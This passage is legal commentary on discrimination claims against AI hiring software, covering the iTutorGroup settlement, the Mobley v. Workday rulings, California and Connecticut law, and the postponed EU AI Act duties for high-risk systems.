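The loss of federal enforcement may matter less for hiring software than these changes suggest. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC had never brought its own case about AI at work, although it filed a brief supporting Mobley. It did sue the tutoring company iTutorGroup over software that automatically rejected older applicants, and the case settled for $365,000. But rejecting people by age is disparate treatment rather than disparate impact. The agency's absence will matter more where claimants need investigators who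 can demand records.

Private claims survive because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review a decision that allowed a disparate impact claim about mortgage lending. This left the decision in place but did not endorse it. A future ruling that disparate impact law is unconstitutional would threaten private claimants much more than the executive order does.

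Age claims by job applicants are particularly uncertain. Judge Lin has allowed them, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Appeals courts in other parts of the country have ruled against such claims. Those rulings do not bind her, but Workday could raise the point again after a final judgment.

Claimants can also use state law. In June 2026, Lin let the *Mobley* plaintiffs continue with claims under California's employment law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). California also requires employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which could preserve the scores a claimant needs. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using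 AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills.

In the EU, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, including software for hiring and public benefits decisions, to manage the quality of their data, document how the system works and build in logging. These duties were to start in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, claimants have to rely mainly on discrimination law and their GDPR rights to personal data and explanations.
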